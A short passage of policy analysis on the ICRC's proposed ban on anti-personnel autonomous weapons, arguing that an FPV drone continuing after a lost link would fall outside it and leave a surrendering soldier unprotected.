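The stricter rules that the ICRC wants would not cover the same drones. It proposes to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by people's presence or whose target profile represents people. An FPV drone chasing a soldier whom its pilot marked a few seconds before the link failed would fall outside that ban, because a person selected the soldier. If the soldier then drops his rifle, only the existing rules protect him, and with the link down nobody can apply them.
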